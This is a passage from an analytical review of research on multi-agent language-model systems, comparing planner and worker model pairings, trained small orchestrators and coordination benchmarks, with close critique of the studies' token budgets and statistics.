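Haiku performs better as a worker than its solo scores would suggest. On BrowseComp-Plus, a public benchmark with a fixed collection of web documents, Haiku alone scored 53 per cent, Sonnet 60 and Opus 68 in the simplest set-up. Haiku was 15 points behind Opus when it managed a whole search, but only 5 points behind as a worker under Opus. The comparison is loose because the two gaps come from different benchmarks, but it is consistent with the narrowing gap between readers in *Minions*.

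Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.5 is better at orchestration than Sonnet 4.5, that a team handles complex searches effectively, and that developers should consider pairing capable planners with cheaper workers. The scores support this for the models tested, but they don't support using a weak planner to direct strong specialists. The all-Sonnet team scored 8 points lower than Opus working alone.

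### How much of the gain comes from extra tokens

A team can read more than a single model because each worker has its own context, the text a model can take into account at one time. The system card for Opus 4.5 doesn't give token limits for the internal benchmark, so the 12-point gain from adding Haiku workers to Opus may come partly from the team having more tokens to work with. A limit of 400,000 tokens applies to a separate test on BrowseComp-Plus, where the planner could search for itself.

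Results for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, suggest that the budget matters. Anthropic compared teams against the best single-agent set-up on two benchmarks. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that require browsing the web, and DeepSearchQA has 900 tasks that require complete lists of answers. The planner again had no tools of its own.

| | BrowseComp | DeepSearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Best single agent (%) | 83.7 | 91.3 |
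| Team (%) | 86.6 | 92.5 |
| Token limit for the single agent | 10 million | 3 or 10 million |
| Token limit for the planner | 1 million | 3 million |
| Limit for each worker | context of 200,000 | 3 million |

The DeepSearchQA scores are F1 scores, which penalise both missing and wrong items. Anthropic first gave the team's BrowseComp score as 86.81 per cent and later corrected it to 86.57.

Once the single agent could use millions of tokens, the team scored only about 3 points higher on one benchmark and 1 point higher on the other. The first gap is about two standard errors if the runs are treated as independent, and the second could easily be noise. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 working alone on BrowseComp improved meaningfully when its token limit rose from 1 million to 10 million. One model with a higher token limit and a way to summarise its own progress may therefore get much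 of the benefit of a team.

Even these comparisons don't equalise total token use, because the limits apply to each worker. On DeepSearchQA, a planner and four workers could use a total of 15 million tokens. The tests of Opus 4.6 also don't mix models, so they don't show whether the planner or the worker matters more.

Extra tokens are a weaker explanation for the 19-point gap between the two planners that directed Sonnet workers, because both ran teams. But Opus may still have used more tokens by starting more workers or sending them back to work more often, just as Claude made four times as many tool calls as GPT-OSS-120B in *MCP-Cosmos*. A fair test would report the tokens used by each pair of planner and worker models, or give every pair the same total.

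### When a developer tests its own models

Anthropic sells all the models in these tests, so it earns money from both when customers follow its advice to combine an expensive planner with cheap workers. The benchmark with the mixed pairs is internal, so outsiders can't rerun it or check whether its questions suit Claude. The planner and workers always came from the same developer, which may have made it easier for them to use each other's instructions and reports. If Opus 4.5 had more practice directing other models during training than Sonnet 4.5 did, the gap between them would be weak evidence about general capability.

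The figures may still be right. Anthropic reports the awkward result that Sonnet workers did no better than Haiku ones, and its correction of the BrowseComp score made the team of models look slightly worse. But an effect as large as 19 points needs confirmation with other developers' models.

In their only test with a real planner, He and colleagues had a Llama model or GPT-4o split a research task into eight web searches, each with its own question. Qwen readers with 0.5B to 14B parameters condensed the pages, and the planner wrote a report. Larger planners consistently produced better-rated reports. Larger readers also improved the ratings and added little cost. With GPT-4o as the planner, using a 14B reader scored 2.3 per cent higher than giving GPT-4o the uncondensed search results, and cost 28 per cent as much.

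The planner's size mattered in this test, where it had to plan, although the answering model's size had mattered little above 70B in the same researchers' question-answering tests. But the planner also writes the reports, which are rated for depth, comprehensiveness and readability, so larger models may score higher simply because they write better. The test has only 20 tasks. Only the comparison among the Llama planners is fair, because they could write at most 4,000 tokens while GPT-4o could write 16,000.

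## Small planners trained to direct stronger models

The weak planners in *PEAR* and *OptAgent* wasted much of their workers' capability, but they had only a prompt to guide them. Training can give a small model practice at directing other models. Most of the planners below have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and some of their workers were among the strongest models of 2025. Most of these planners learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour that earned the most reward.

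### Choosing one model for the whole request

The simplest trained planner is a router, a small model that sends each whole request to one larger model. RouterDC (2024) learns from records of how often each larger model answered each training question correctly. MASRouter (2025) also picks a collaboration pattern and gives each model a role, but it chooses both from lists that people wrote.

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained two routers, RouterDC and MASRouter, on the same seven worker models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. They kept the workers' reasoning and output short. Averaged over four benchmarks, RouterDC scored 52 per cent and MASRouter 57 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 64 per cent. A fixed rule that sent each benchmark to its best worker would have scored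 68.5 per cent.

Routers can probably do better than these results suggest. RouterDC had only 500 training questions, and it scored 59 per cent on the mathematics questions, below the 73 per cent or so expected from choosing among the seven workers at random. Still, RouterDC did not beat the best single model, which is consistent with the findings in *LLMRouterBench*.

A router that picks one worker can score no higher than the perfect selector in the selection model, but a planner that splits tasks or gives one worker's output to another can in principle score higher.

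### Rewarding a planner for results

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong trained the small open model Qwen3-8B as a planner and called the result Orchestrator-8B. In each of up to 50 turns, it reasons about the task so far, calls a tool and reads the reply. Its tools are web search, search over a local collection, a Python interpreter, task-specific functions, and other language models. In the main tests, those models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, two general open models, and several models specialized in code or mathematics.

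To the planner, each model is another tool with a name and a description. To write the descriptions, the researchers ran each model on ten sample tasks and had another model summarise the successes and failures. The description of Qwen3-32B, for instance, lists biology as a strength and exact chemical names as a weakness.

During training, the planner attempts each task several times. The reward for a successful attempt is a weighted sum of scores for correctness, cost, speed and how often it used each tool, with weights that represent a user's preferences. Failed attempts get no reward, however cheap they were. The training software rescales each score within the group of attempts, so the cheapest attempt gets 1 for cost and the most expensive gets 0.

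Suppose the weights are 1 for correctness and 0.5 for cost, and the planner makes three attempts. One is correct and costs 10 cents, one is correct and costs 30 cents, and one is wrong and costs 20 cents. Their scores are 1.5, 1 and 0, which average 0.83. Training then makes the planner more likely to repeat the choices in an attempt that scored above the average, and less likely to repeat those in an attempt that scored below it. If all three attempts were correct, only cost would separate their scores. Training therefore pushes the planner hardest to save money on tasks it can already solve.

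The training tasks were reasoning questions from a public collection and about 4,000 synthetic tasks in ten fields, such as finance, medicine and travel. For each field, a language model invented a database and a set of functions, then wrote requests and the function calls that would fulfil them. The researchers discarded tasks that models couldn't solve in eight attempts and tasks that needed no action. They also varied the available tools and their prices from task to task, so the planner couldn't learn to choose the same tool every time.

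### How much the strong models contribute

Su and colleagues tested the planner on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has expert-level questions from many fields, and they used only those without images. FRAMES has questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench has customer-service conversations about telecoms, retail and airlines. In the table, "basic" tools are search, code and task-specific functions, and the cost is the average for HLE and FRAMES.

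| Model in charge | Tools | HLE (%) | FRAMES (%) | τ²-Bench (%) | Cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Basic | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Basic and models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B | Basic and models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic and models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |
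| Claude Opus 4.1 | Basic | 19.8 | 63.5 | 46.0 | 76.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Basic and models | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 |

Su and colleagues emphasise that the small planner beat GPT-5 on HLE, by 37.1 to 35.1, but GPT-5 had only search and code, while the planner could also consult GPT-5 and six other models. The planner's lead on τ²-Bench is uncertain because OpenAI reported a higher score for GPT-5, 84.2 per cent, which the researchers couldn't reproduce. Still, the comparison shows that a small planner that can consult GPT-5 can match GPT-5 working alone for about a third of the cost.

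The comparison with the untrained model is more informative, because both versions had the same tools. On HLE, access to the other models raised Qwen3-8B's score by 26 points, and training added another 6.5. On each of the three benchmarks, 80 to 85 per cent of the total rise came from access to the models. Training had a larger effect on cost, cutting it by two-thirds.

The trained planner also outscored GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on HLE at any given cost when the maximum number of turns was varied from 10 to 100.

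Training also made the planner better at following users' preferences. For example, one sample user's company has confidential data and wants to avoid outside services, so the preference weights favour local search and open models. On HLE with such preferences added, the trained planner scored 46.7 on a measure that combines success with compliance, compared with 40.2 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 25.3 for the untrained Qwen3-8B. The trained planner had an advantage because this measure closely resembles its training reward.

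### How untrained planners delegate

In a preliminary test, Su and colleagues had GPT-5 and the untrained Qwen3-8B direct other models on 300 HLE questions. Each could call four models and was asked to get the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B delegated to GPT-5 in 73 per cent of cases, while GPT-5 chose itself or GPT-5-mini in 98 per cent.

The main tests showed similar patterns. Qwen3-8B called GPT-5 six times per task on average. GPT-5 called GPT-5-mini 5.6 times and another copy of itself 2.7 times. Llama 3.3 70B called another copy of itself in more than half of its model calls, and had the lowest HLE score of any planner with the full set of tools. Su and colleagues identify a bias towards the strongest model regardless of price and another towards close relatives of the planner.

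The second bias helps explain why GPT-5's HLE score fell from 35.1 to 21.2 when it gained access to other models. It could have ignored them, since it still had all its earlier tools, but it gave much of the work to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model. However, the researchers describe the same prompt template for both tests, so the instruction to keep costs low probably applied here too. Handing work to GPT-5-mini follows that instruction, and GPT-5's cost did fall by 12 cents. The result shows that a highly capable model can delegate badly when prompted this way, but it is weak evidence that GPT-5 can't plan well.

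The trained planner spread its calls more evenly. Per task, it made 1.6 calls to GPT-5, 1.7 to GPT-5-mini, 1.3 to Qwen3-32B and 3.3 to search and code. This mix suggests that it divided the work, although Su and colleagues don't report how many calls contained the whole question.

GPT-5, the strongest worker, scored 23.4 per cent on HLE and 66.3 on FRAMES without tools. If it also had no tools when answering the planner's calls, as the set-up suggests, then forwarding every question to it would have produced about the same scores. The trained planner scored 37.1 and 76.3, so it must have added something, for instance by searching first and passing on what it found, or by comparing several answers.

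### A plan written before the work starts

The Conductor, a 7B planner that Nielsen and colleagues trained at Sakana AI, is clearer evidence about planning itself, because it writes the whole plan before any worker starts and its main version never sees the results. After reasoning about the task, it outputs three lists: the worker for each step, the instructions for each step, and the earlier results that each worker may read. A plan can have up to five steps, and the last worker's output is the final answer. The workers therefore do all the checking and combining.

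A plan's reward is 0 if software can't read its three lists, 0.5 if the lists are readable but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. The Conductor can therefore learn the format even on problems that its plans never solve. Training used 960 problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. In each of 200 rounds, the Conductor wrote 64 plans for each of four problems, or about 51,000 plans in total.

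The prompt also included examples of successful plans. Examples from unrelated kinds of task worked better than relevant ones. On programming problems, they raised the final score from 58 to 64 per cent. Nielsen and colleagues think that relevant examples encouraged the model to copy a known plan instead of looking for a better one.

The Conductor, a 7B planner, succeeds partly by assigning much of the planning to stronger models. One programming problem asks for the number of stretches of a list that contain every distinct value in the list. The Conductor told one worker to develop an efficient algorithm and a second to implement it in Python. These instructions would suit almost any programming problem, and they left the difficult reasoning to the first worker. For harder programming problems, the trained Conductor used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to plan the solution and GPT-5 to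 write the final code.

With the workers reasoning at full length, the Conductor averaged 77.3 per cent over seven benchmarks, and GPT-5, the best worker, averaged 74.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-5 on two of the seven, so sending each benchmark to its best worker would have averaged 75.8. The Conductor's remaining lead of about 1.5 points would have to come from choosing workers better within each benchmark and from the plans themselves.

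The margin was much larger when the researchers limited each worker to 4,096 tokens of output and minimal reasoning, the same conditions in which the Conductor had trained.

| Benchmark | Best worker, limited (%) | Conductor, limited (%) | Best worker, full reasoning (%) | Conductor, full reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 46.7 | 66.7 | 90.8 | 93.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.3 | 81.3 | 84.8 | 87.5 |
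| BigCodeBench (programming) | 35.8 | 37.8 | 37.5 | 37.9 |

The Conductor had not trained on any of these benchmarks. AIME has only 30 questions, so the Conductor's 20-point lead there amounts to six questions, and its lead with full reasoning is less than one question.

The plans seem to replace some of the reasoning that the limits prevented. The Conductor used about three steps per question on average, so its workers could together write more than one worker could alone. A single model also did better with more room to write. When Gemini 2.5 Pro's output limit was five times as high, its average on the four other benchmarks rose from 64.1 to 67.6 per cent, compared with 72.4 for the Conductor. But more text doesn't fully explain the Conductor's advantage, since the three strongest workers' averages changed by less than a point when each had up to five chances to revise its own answers.

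### Planning one milestone at a time

*E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that a trained planner gains from splitting tasks well. Its 7B planner sets an intermediate goal, divides it into subtasks and assigns them to workers, then reads a summary of the results before setting the next goal. A version trained to plan the whole task at once, with everything else unchanged, scored 6.0 points lower on mathematics, 5.8 lower on simulated household and shopping tasks, and 3.9 lower on research questions. It also used 27 to 85 per cent more tokens.

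Planning in stages makes it harder to decide which choices to reward, since a long run contains many decisions but only one outcome. Liu and colleagues therefore returned the planner to a point partway through a run, had it try several alternative milestones or plans from there, and completed the run from each. They based each decision's reward on how many of its continuations succeeded and how many there were.

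A decision's reward is the estimated probability that its success rate is higher than that of a decision whose continuations all failed. One success in one continuation earns 0.83, and four successes in four earn 0.996, although both have a success rate of 100 per cent. A decision with no successes earns 0.5. Using the plain success rate instead lowered scores by 1.7 to 3.3 points. The planner also received smaller rewards for low cost and for plans that software could execute.

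During training, the planner directed only copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the model from which it was itself trained. It saw them as a cheap, weak worker and an expensive, strong one, but the two differed only in how much text they could take in. The planner therefore had no practice at directing a more capable model. In a later test, GPT-5-mini took over as the worker:

| Arrangement | AIME 2025 (%) | ALFWorld, household tasks (%) | GAIA, research (%) | HLE (%) |
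|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone, with tools | 45.1 | 87.1 | 29.1 | 16.8 |
| GPT-5-mini alone, revising its attempts | 50.2 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 17.9 |
| MAS-Zero, an untrained 7B planner | 52.0 | 90.2 | 33.5 | 19.1 |
| E³-Orch, a trained 7B planner | 63.8 | 95.1 | 45.7 | 26.2 |

All four arrangements had the same tools. The weak planner raised the stronger worker's GAIA score by about 15 points over the better of the two results for GPT-5-mini alone. Two other planners, trained from the same 7B model with different methods, scored 42 and 43 per cent on GAIA, so most of the improvement seems to come from training the planner at all, and only a little from the new method. MAS-Zero organises its work differently, so its score is only a rough guide to what the 7B model could do without training.

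The arrangements didn't have equal token budgets. Liu and colleagues measure token use by the workers' output and leave out the planner's. Their planner did better than rival planners by this measure, but that doesn't show how GPT-5-mini would perform alone if it could use as many tokens as the whole team.

### New workers and new tasks

A trained planner would be of little use if developers had to retrain it whenever a new model came out. Su and colleagues tested this by replacing all the models that their planner could call. Claude Opus 4.1 was now the strongest, and GPT-5 was no longer available as a worker. These are the percentages with the new pool:

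| Planner | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 12.6 | 34.9 | 38.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 17.8 | 53.6 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5 | 16.4 | 54.8 | 44.8 |
| Orchestrator-8B | 22.0 | 73.8 | 48.8 |

The trained planner still did best, and its lead over the untrained version grew, from 7 points to 39 on FRAMES. The untrained planner had done fairly well by relying on GPT-5 when it was in the pool, but it got much less from the new workers.

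The trained planner could still direct models that were supposedly new to it, but its HLE score fell from 37.1 to 22.0 per cent and its τ²-Bench score from 80.2 to 48.8. One of these models, Gemma 3 27B, had been on the list of training tools in a different role. Claude Opus 4.1, working alone with the basic tools, was only 2 to 3 points behind the planner's reduced scores on these two benchmarks, though it was 10 points behind on FRAMES. A small planner can make good use of strong specialists, but it can't make up for their absence. Changing the prices made almost no difference to the scores.

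The Conductor needed extra training before it could adapt to a different set of workers. It was first trained with every worker always available, and it learned not to use the open models on most tasks. Nielsen and colleagues trained it further on random subsets of the workers. With only open models as workers and the limits on output in place, it then beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10 per cent. The open models had been in its original pool, however, so this tests a new combination of workers rather than new workers.

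In tests by Liu and colleagues, adding a 14B worker to the pool raised the trained planner's score on GAIA from 20.5 to 23.1 per cent without retraining, while MASRouter's score fell from 15.1 to 8.5 per cent. The 7B planner's prompt ranks the workers by ability and price, so a new worker changes the prompt, whereas the router had more options to choose from.

Evidence on new tasks is more limited. Some of Su's synthetic training tasks are about travel and online shopping, which are close to the airline and retail conversations in τ²-Bench. HLE and FRAMES are less similar to the training data, and in the main tests training raised scores on them by nearly as much (6.5 and 7.4 points) as on τ²-Bench (7.9 points). But nearly all these tests have a short answer or an end state that software or a grading model can check. Reinforcement learning needs such a check for its reward, and a report on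 whether a retailer is well managed can't be checked as clearly as a debt ratio.

### Telling the planner what its workers can do

A planner can learn what workers are good at through trial and error in training, or from tests run in advance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, gave a model 48 questions in four subjects, ordered by difficulty, and recorded which ones it answered correctly. They then trained a small network that combines this record with each new request, estimates how well the model would handle the request alone, and decides how many roles to use and which roles exchange messages.

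This network isn't a language model and doesn't split the task. A single model plays all the roles, so the record describes that model instead of comparing several specialists. The results show how useful the information is, but provide little evidence about decomposition.

Without the record, the system used 155 per cent more tokens, and its average score over three benchmarks fell by 3 points. When a written description of the model's size and characteristics replaced the record, the system used about twice as many tokens as with the record and scored 3.1 points lower. The descriptions that Su and colleagues used came from trial runs and may be more informative. Even so, a short test of a worker might be more useful to a small planner than a paragraph about the worker's reputation.

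The record saved tokens mainly because the system could use fewer roles on easy questions. With three stronger models (GPT-4o, GLM 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), the system used 36 per cent fewer tokens than a rival method on a general-knowledge benchmark and scored 2.8 points higher on average. Most of the gain in score came from GPT-4o, which the researchers had also used to help choose the 48 questions. With GLM 5.1, the system answered just one more question correctly than the rival method, out of 153.

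### Results from 2025 and the models of 2026

The claims to have beaten the best available models are out of date. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and developers have since released considerably stronger models. The score of 37.1 per cent on HLE shows what an 8B planner could achieve with the workers of that time, but it does not show how the planner would compare with a current model working alone.

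Stronger workers should raise the scores of these systems too, but the planner's contribution may shrink. The Conductor added much less when its workers could reason at length, and newer models generally do more of their own planning and checking. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, answered 82 per cent of the general-knowledge questions alone and 88 per cent as a team of copies. That was a gain of nine questions, compared with about 19 for GPT-4o. In *MS-Eval*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 did worse when they could delegate, but they were the planners, not the workers. A more direct test would have a small trained planner direct current models and compare the results with those of the best current model alone, at equal cost.

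### What training supplies

Training teaches a small planner three things that one might expect only a generally capable model to know. It learns which worker suits which kind of task, although GPT-5's poor delegation suggests that general capability doesn't guarantee this. It learns to write plans that software can execute, which the weakest planners in earlier experiments may have been unable to do. It also learns procedures that work for many tasks. Early in training, the Conductor gave sensible instructions but rarely asked for checks. By the end, it often had one worker plan, another carry out the plan and a third verify the result.

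The size of the planner still matters after training. Nielsen and colleagues trained a 3B Conductor in the same way as the 7B one. Both learned to use the same workers in the same proportions, but the 7B version did better on programming problems, which the researchers attribute to better instructions. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a 7B planner beat a 3B one on all seven benchmarks, by an average of 3.8 points. A very small model seems able to learn to choose workers, but writing instructions for them still benefits from a more capable model.

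The 3B planner still scored 15.2 per cent on GAIA when directing 7B workers, the pairing that *Dr. MAS* did not include. A 7B worker alone with the same tools scored between 3 and 5 per cent.

The workers can supply knowledge of the subject, as when the Conductor asks a stronger model to develop the algorithm. This works if at least one worker sees enough of the problem to plan a solution. In the retailer example, no worker sees both companies' accounts, so a small planner would have to notice the problem with leases itself, or first show a stronger model the whole request and ask what the workers should look for.

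## Whether general capability predicts coordination

An 8B model trained to direct other models did so better than GPT-5 with the same tools, so planning skill is at least partly separate from general capability. Among models without such training, general capability might still predict planning skill well enough for a developer to choose a planner from a capability ranking. Researchers have looked for a link by comparing many models. This can show whether more capable models tend to form better teams, but the models also differ in their developers and training tasks, and either difference could produce the same pattern.

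### Nine models in five arrangements

Kim and colleagues ran 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a way of organising agents. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with scores on the Intelligence Index from 42 to 71, and six benchmarks. (Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks.) The five arrangements were:

- a single agent
- three independent workers, with an aggregator that joins their outputs without comparing them
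- three workers that debate with one another
- a central planner with three workers
- a hybrid, in which a central planner's workers can also exchange messages

In the main runs, one model fills every role, so moving from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 upgrades the planner and all three workers at once. The results therefore can't show which upgrade made the difference.

The researchers summarised the results with a regression, a formula that predicts each configuration's success rate from a weighted sum of its features. The features include the model's index score, the number of tools, the number of agents and a single agent's success rate. The formula measures each feature in standard deviations, and one standard deviation of the index is roughly ten points. The index has a weight of 0.126, so with everything else at its average, a model that scores ten points higher should succeed about 13 percentage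 points more often. The relationship looked like a straight line, with no sign of levelling off.

But that weight applies to single agents as well as to teams. If capability predicted coordination, capable models would gain more than weak ones from working as a team. Two terms in the formula could detect this. One combines the index with each arrangement's efficiency, and the other combines it with the number of messages the agents exchange. Both terms have weights close to zero, and chance alone would often produce values as large (p = 0.65 and p = 0.46). As far as this regression can show, capable models form better teams mainly because they are better at the tasks.

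The full formula explains about 37 per cent of the variation in success rates among configurations held back from the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A formula with only the index, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 per cent. The coordination measures add so little partly because each has one fixed value per arrangement, whatever the model or task, so they give hardly more information than the arrangement's name. The simpler formula has the better AIC, a score that penalises complexity and is better when lower (−238.8 against −236.3), although Kim and colleagues state that the full formula has the best.

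Capability doesn't account for all of that 36 per cent either. Each benchmark has a different number of tools, from 2 to 16, so differences in tool count are also differences between benchmarks, some of which are easier than others. In an earlier version with 180 configurations, Kim and colleagues reported an R² of 0.524. It fell after they added two benchmarks, which suggests that the earlier formula was partly fitted to the particular tasks in the sample.

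The evidence for the capability effect is also weaker than might be expected from 260 configurations. The p-value is 0.008 if every configuration is treated as independent, but 0.059 after correcting for configurations that share a benchmark. Even that correction doesn't account for there being only nine models. All three OpenAI models have higher index scores than all three Anthropic models, so the estimated effect is partly a comparison between the two companies.

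### What a planner adds on different tasks

The averages combine very different results from different tasks. On Finance Agent, a set of 50 questions for financial analysts, a central planner with three workers raised success from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. On PlanCraft, the Minecraft-like game, the same arrangement cut success from 56.8 to 28.2 per cent, a relative loss of 50.3 per cent. The same nine models produced both results, so capability can't explain the difference.

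The runs described earlier suggest that the structure of the task predicts coordination. Three workers could do the financial research in parallel, but crafting the stone wall took three short steps in a fixed order, so there was no useful way to divide the work.

The independent workers provide a rough way to separate the planner's contribution from the benefit of having more workers. These are the success rates in per cent, some of them computed from the reported relative changes:

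| Benchmark | Single agent | Three workers, no planner | Three workers, central planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| PlanCraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34 | 35 | 28 |

On Finance Agent, using three workers without a planner accounted for about 20 of the 28 points. On PlanCraft, the planned team did badly but still beat the unplanned one by 11 points. Compared with the unplanned team, the planner helped on five of the six benchmarks, by 6 to 11 points. However, the unplanned team joined three outputs without comparing them, which is such a poor method that almost any planner would seem to help.

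Using more tokens may also explain part of the gain on Finance Agent. Kim and colleagues say they gave teams and single agents equal budgets. But they also report that single agents had nearly the same average success rate as centrally planned teams, and about three times as much success per thousand tokens. This implies that those teams used about three times as many tokens.

### The 45 per cent threshold

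Kim and colleagues' main practical conclusion is that a team stops being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of the tasks. The figure comes from their regression, in which adding agents has a small general benefit of 0.040 and a penalty of 0.236 for each standard deviation by which the single agent's success rate exceeds the average. The two cancel at 0.17 standard deviations above the average (0.040/0.236), which the researchers convert to about 45 per cent.

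The weights for the general benefit and the penalty are both uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the benefit runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the penalty were known exactly, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The penalty's p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105 after the correction for shared benchmarks.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless call this saturation effect their most robust finding and give it a corrected p-value of 0.004. That p-value belongs to another term in the formula, the single agent's success rate by itself, which has a positive weight. The positive weight means that teams do better on tasks that single agents also do well, which is unsurprising and isn't evidence for or against a threshold.

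With eight models tested on each of the two newest benchmarks, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of the 16 cases (94 per cent). The published scores reproduce this figure if the single agent is compared with the best of the four team arrangements. But under that comparison, the rule could look accurate even if coordination had no effect. Each score is based on only 20 tasks, so the best of four team scores will often beat a low single-agent score by luck, and will rarely beat a high one.

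For teams with a central planner, the rule is right in 12 of the 16 cases. The planned team did worse in all seven cases where the model alone scored 45 per cent or more, but it did better in only five of the nine cases where the model scored less. The scores therefore support the warning against teams of already successful agents more than the idea that weaker agents will benefit from a team.

The three newer models that share an index score of 75 gained different amounts from a central planner on the web-research benchmark: 3 points for GPT-5.2, 8 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 14 for Gemini 3.0 Flash. The index couldn't have predicted these differences, but solo scores on the same benchmark did. The model with the lowest solo score gained the most, although some of that pattern may be luck.

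The formula picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the held-back configurations from the original models. For each of the three new models, it picked the hybrid, with a predicted success rate of 56 per cent. The hybrid scored only 39 to 44 per cent, and a simpler arrangement beat it every time. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Given these results, even the practical rule needs testing on a developer's own tasks.

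### Weak planners with strong workers

A smaller experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closer to the question of planner against worker. On the web-research benchmark, they gave the planner's role to a strong model and the workers' roles to a weak one from the same developer, then reversed them. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the last column computed from the differences they report:

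| Strong and weak model | Strong planner, weak workers | Weak planner, strong workers | Strong model in every role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5-nano | 19 | 21 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 3.7 | 37 | 42 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 | 23 | 37 |

In all three families, a weak planner with strong workers did slightly better than a strong planner with weak workers, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the workers' capability matters more than the planner's. But the gaps are only two to five questions in a hundred and could be due to chance, even taken together. In *PEAR* and in Anthropic's search tests, the better model helped much more as the planner than as a worker. The type of task doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Anthropic's workers were also searching for information.

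The paper's Claude results are inconsistent. The table implies that Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 per cent when it filled every role, so replacing the planner with Sonnet 3.7 lowered the score by one point. A chart shows the all-Sonnet 4.5 team scoring 32 per cent, which would mean the weaker planner raised the score by ten points. Only the lower figure supports the claim that Claude teams benefit from a weak planner.

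With OpenAI and Google models, using a weak model as either planner or worker lowered the score by 13 to 19 points. The weak model may not be the only reason, because a team in which Gemini 2.5 Pro planned for GPT-5 workers scored 17 per cent, the lowest of all, although neither model is weak. Mixing models may itself have lowered scores, for instance if the planner's instructions didn't suit a different model or the planner misread that model's reports. However, mixed teams that debated as equals scored on average 2 points higher than teams made up only of the stronger model.

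These results show that a strong planner can't be relied on to make up for weak workers. They don't favour a weak planner, though, since no team with one clearly beat a team that used the strong model in every role.

### Two models in one maze

A planner has to communicate clearly with other models, which solo tests don't measure. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests this with mazes on a six-by-six grid. Two agents each receive a copy of the same maze with about half the cells hidden, and together the two copies show every cell. The agents have up to 50 turns of conversation and must agree on each move, without instructions on how to describe a position or which of them should lead. A grading model then extracts the agreed route from the transcript. The score measures how much of the distance to the goal the route covers, so a partly correct route gets some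 credit.

The researchers tested 32 models. Each one also solved mazes alone, first with a complete map and then with both incomplete copies of the map. The second solo test shows how much difficulty comes from piecing the map together. About half the models were almost perfect with the complete map, and about a third did significantly worse with the two incomplete maps. Almost every model did worse working with a copy of itself than working alone.

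For example, in one failed run, two copies of Grok 3 exchanged coordinates, but one gave the row first and the other gave the column first. Neither noticed, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. When one reported a wall where the other saw a clear path, the one that saw a clear path apologised and accepted the wall. The two retailer workers in the earlier example failed in much the same way, by reporting correct figures under different definitions of debt.

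Larger models and models that reason step by step tended to do better in pairs, so general capability helps. But Grok 3 and Kimi K2 did worse than the smaller Grok 3 mini. Some small models, such as GPT-5-nano, did much worse in pairs than alone. Davidson and colleagues suspect that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, preserves skill at tasks better than skill at collaborating.

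When the two partners were different models, the result depended heavily on which one spoke first. The pair's total capability can't explain this difference, because it is the same in either order. The researchers then had a stronger model take the weaker one's place for the first two to eight turns before handing over, which closed much of the gap.

The first speaker probably matters because it chooses how to describe the maze and proposes a way of working, much as a planner does when it writes instructions. But neither agent can assign work to the other, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about planners. It still suggests that a developer who can use a strong model only briefly should use it at the start.

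Programming agents seem to have similar trouble. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says the best agents lose nearly half their capability when two share the work.

### When capable models don't share what they know

Models can also fail to pass on information that a partner has asked for. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with ten copies of a model playing a 20-round game. The agents start with 100 different pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces. A public list shows who holds each piece. Sending a piece costs nothing, the sender keeps its own copy, and the prompt instructs every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

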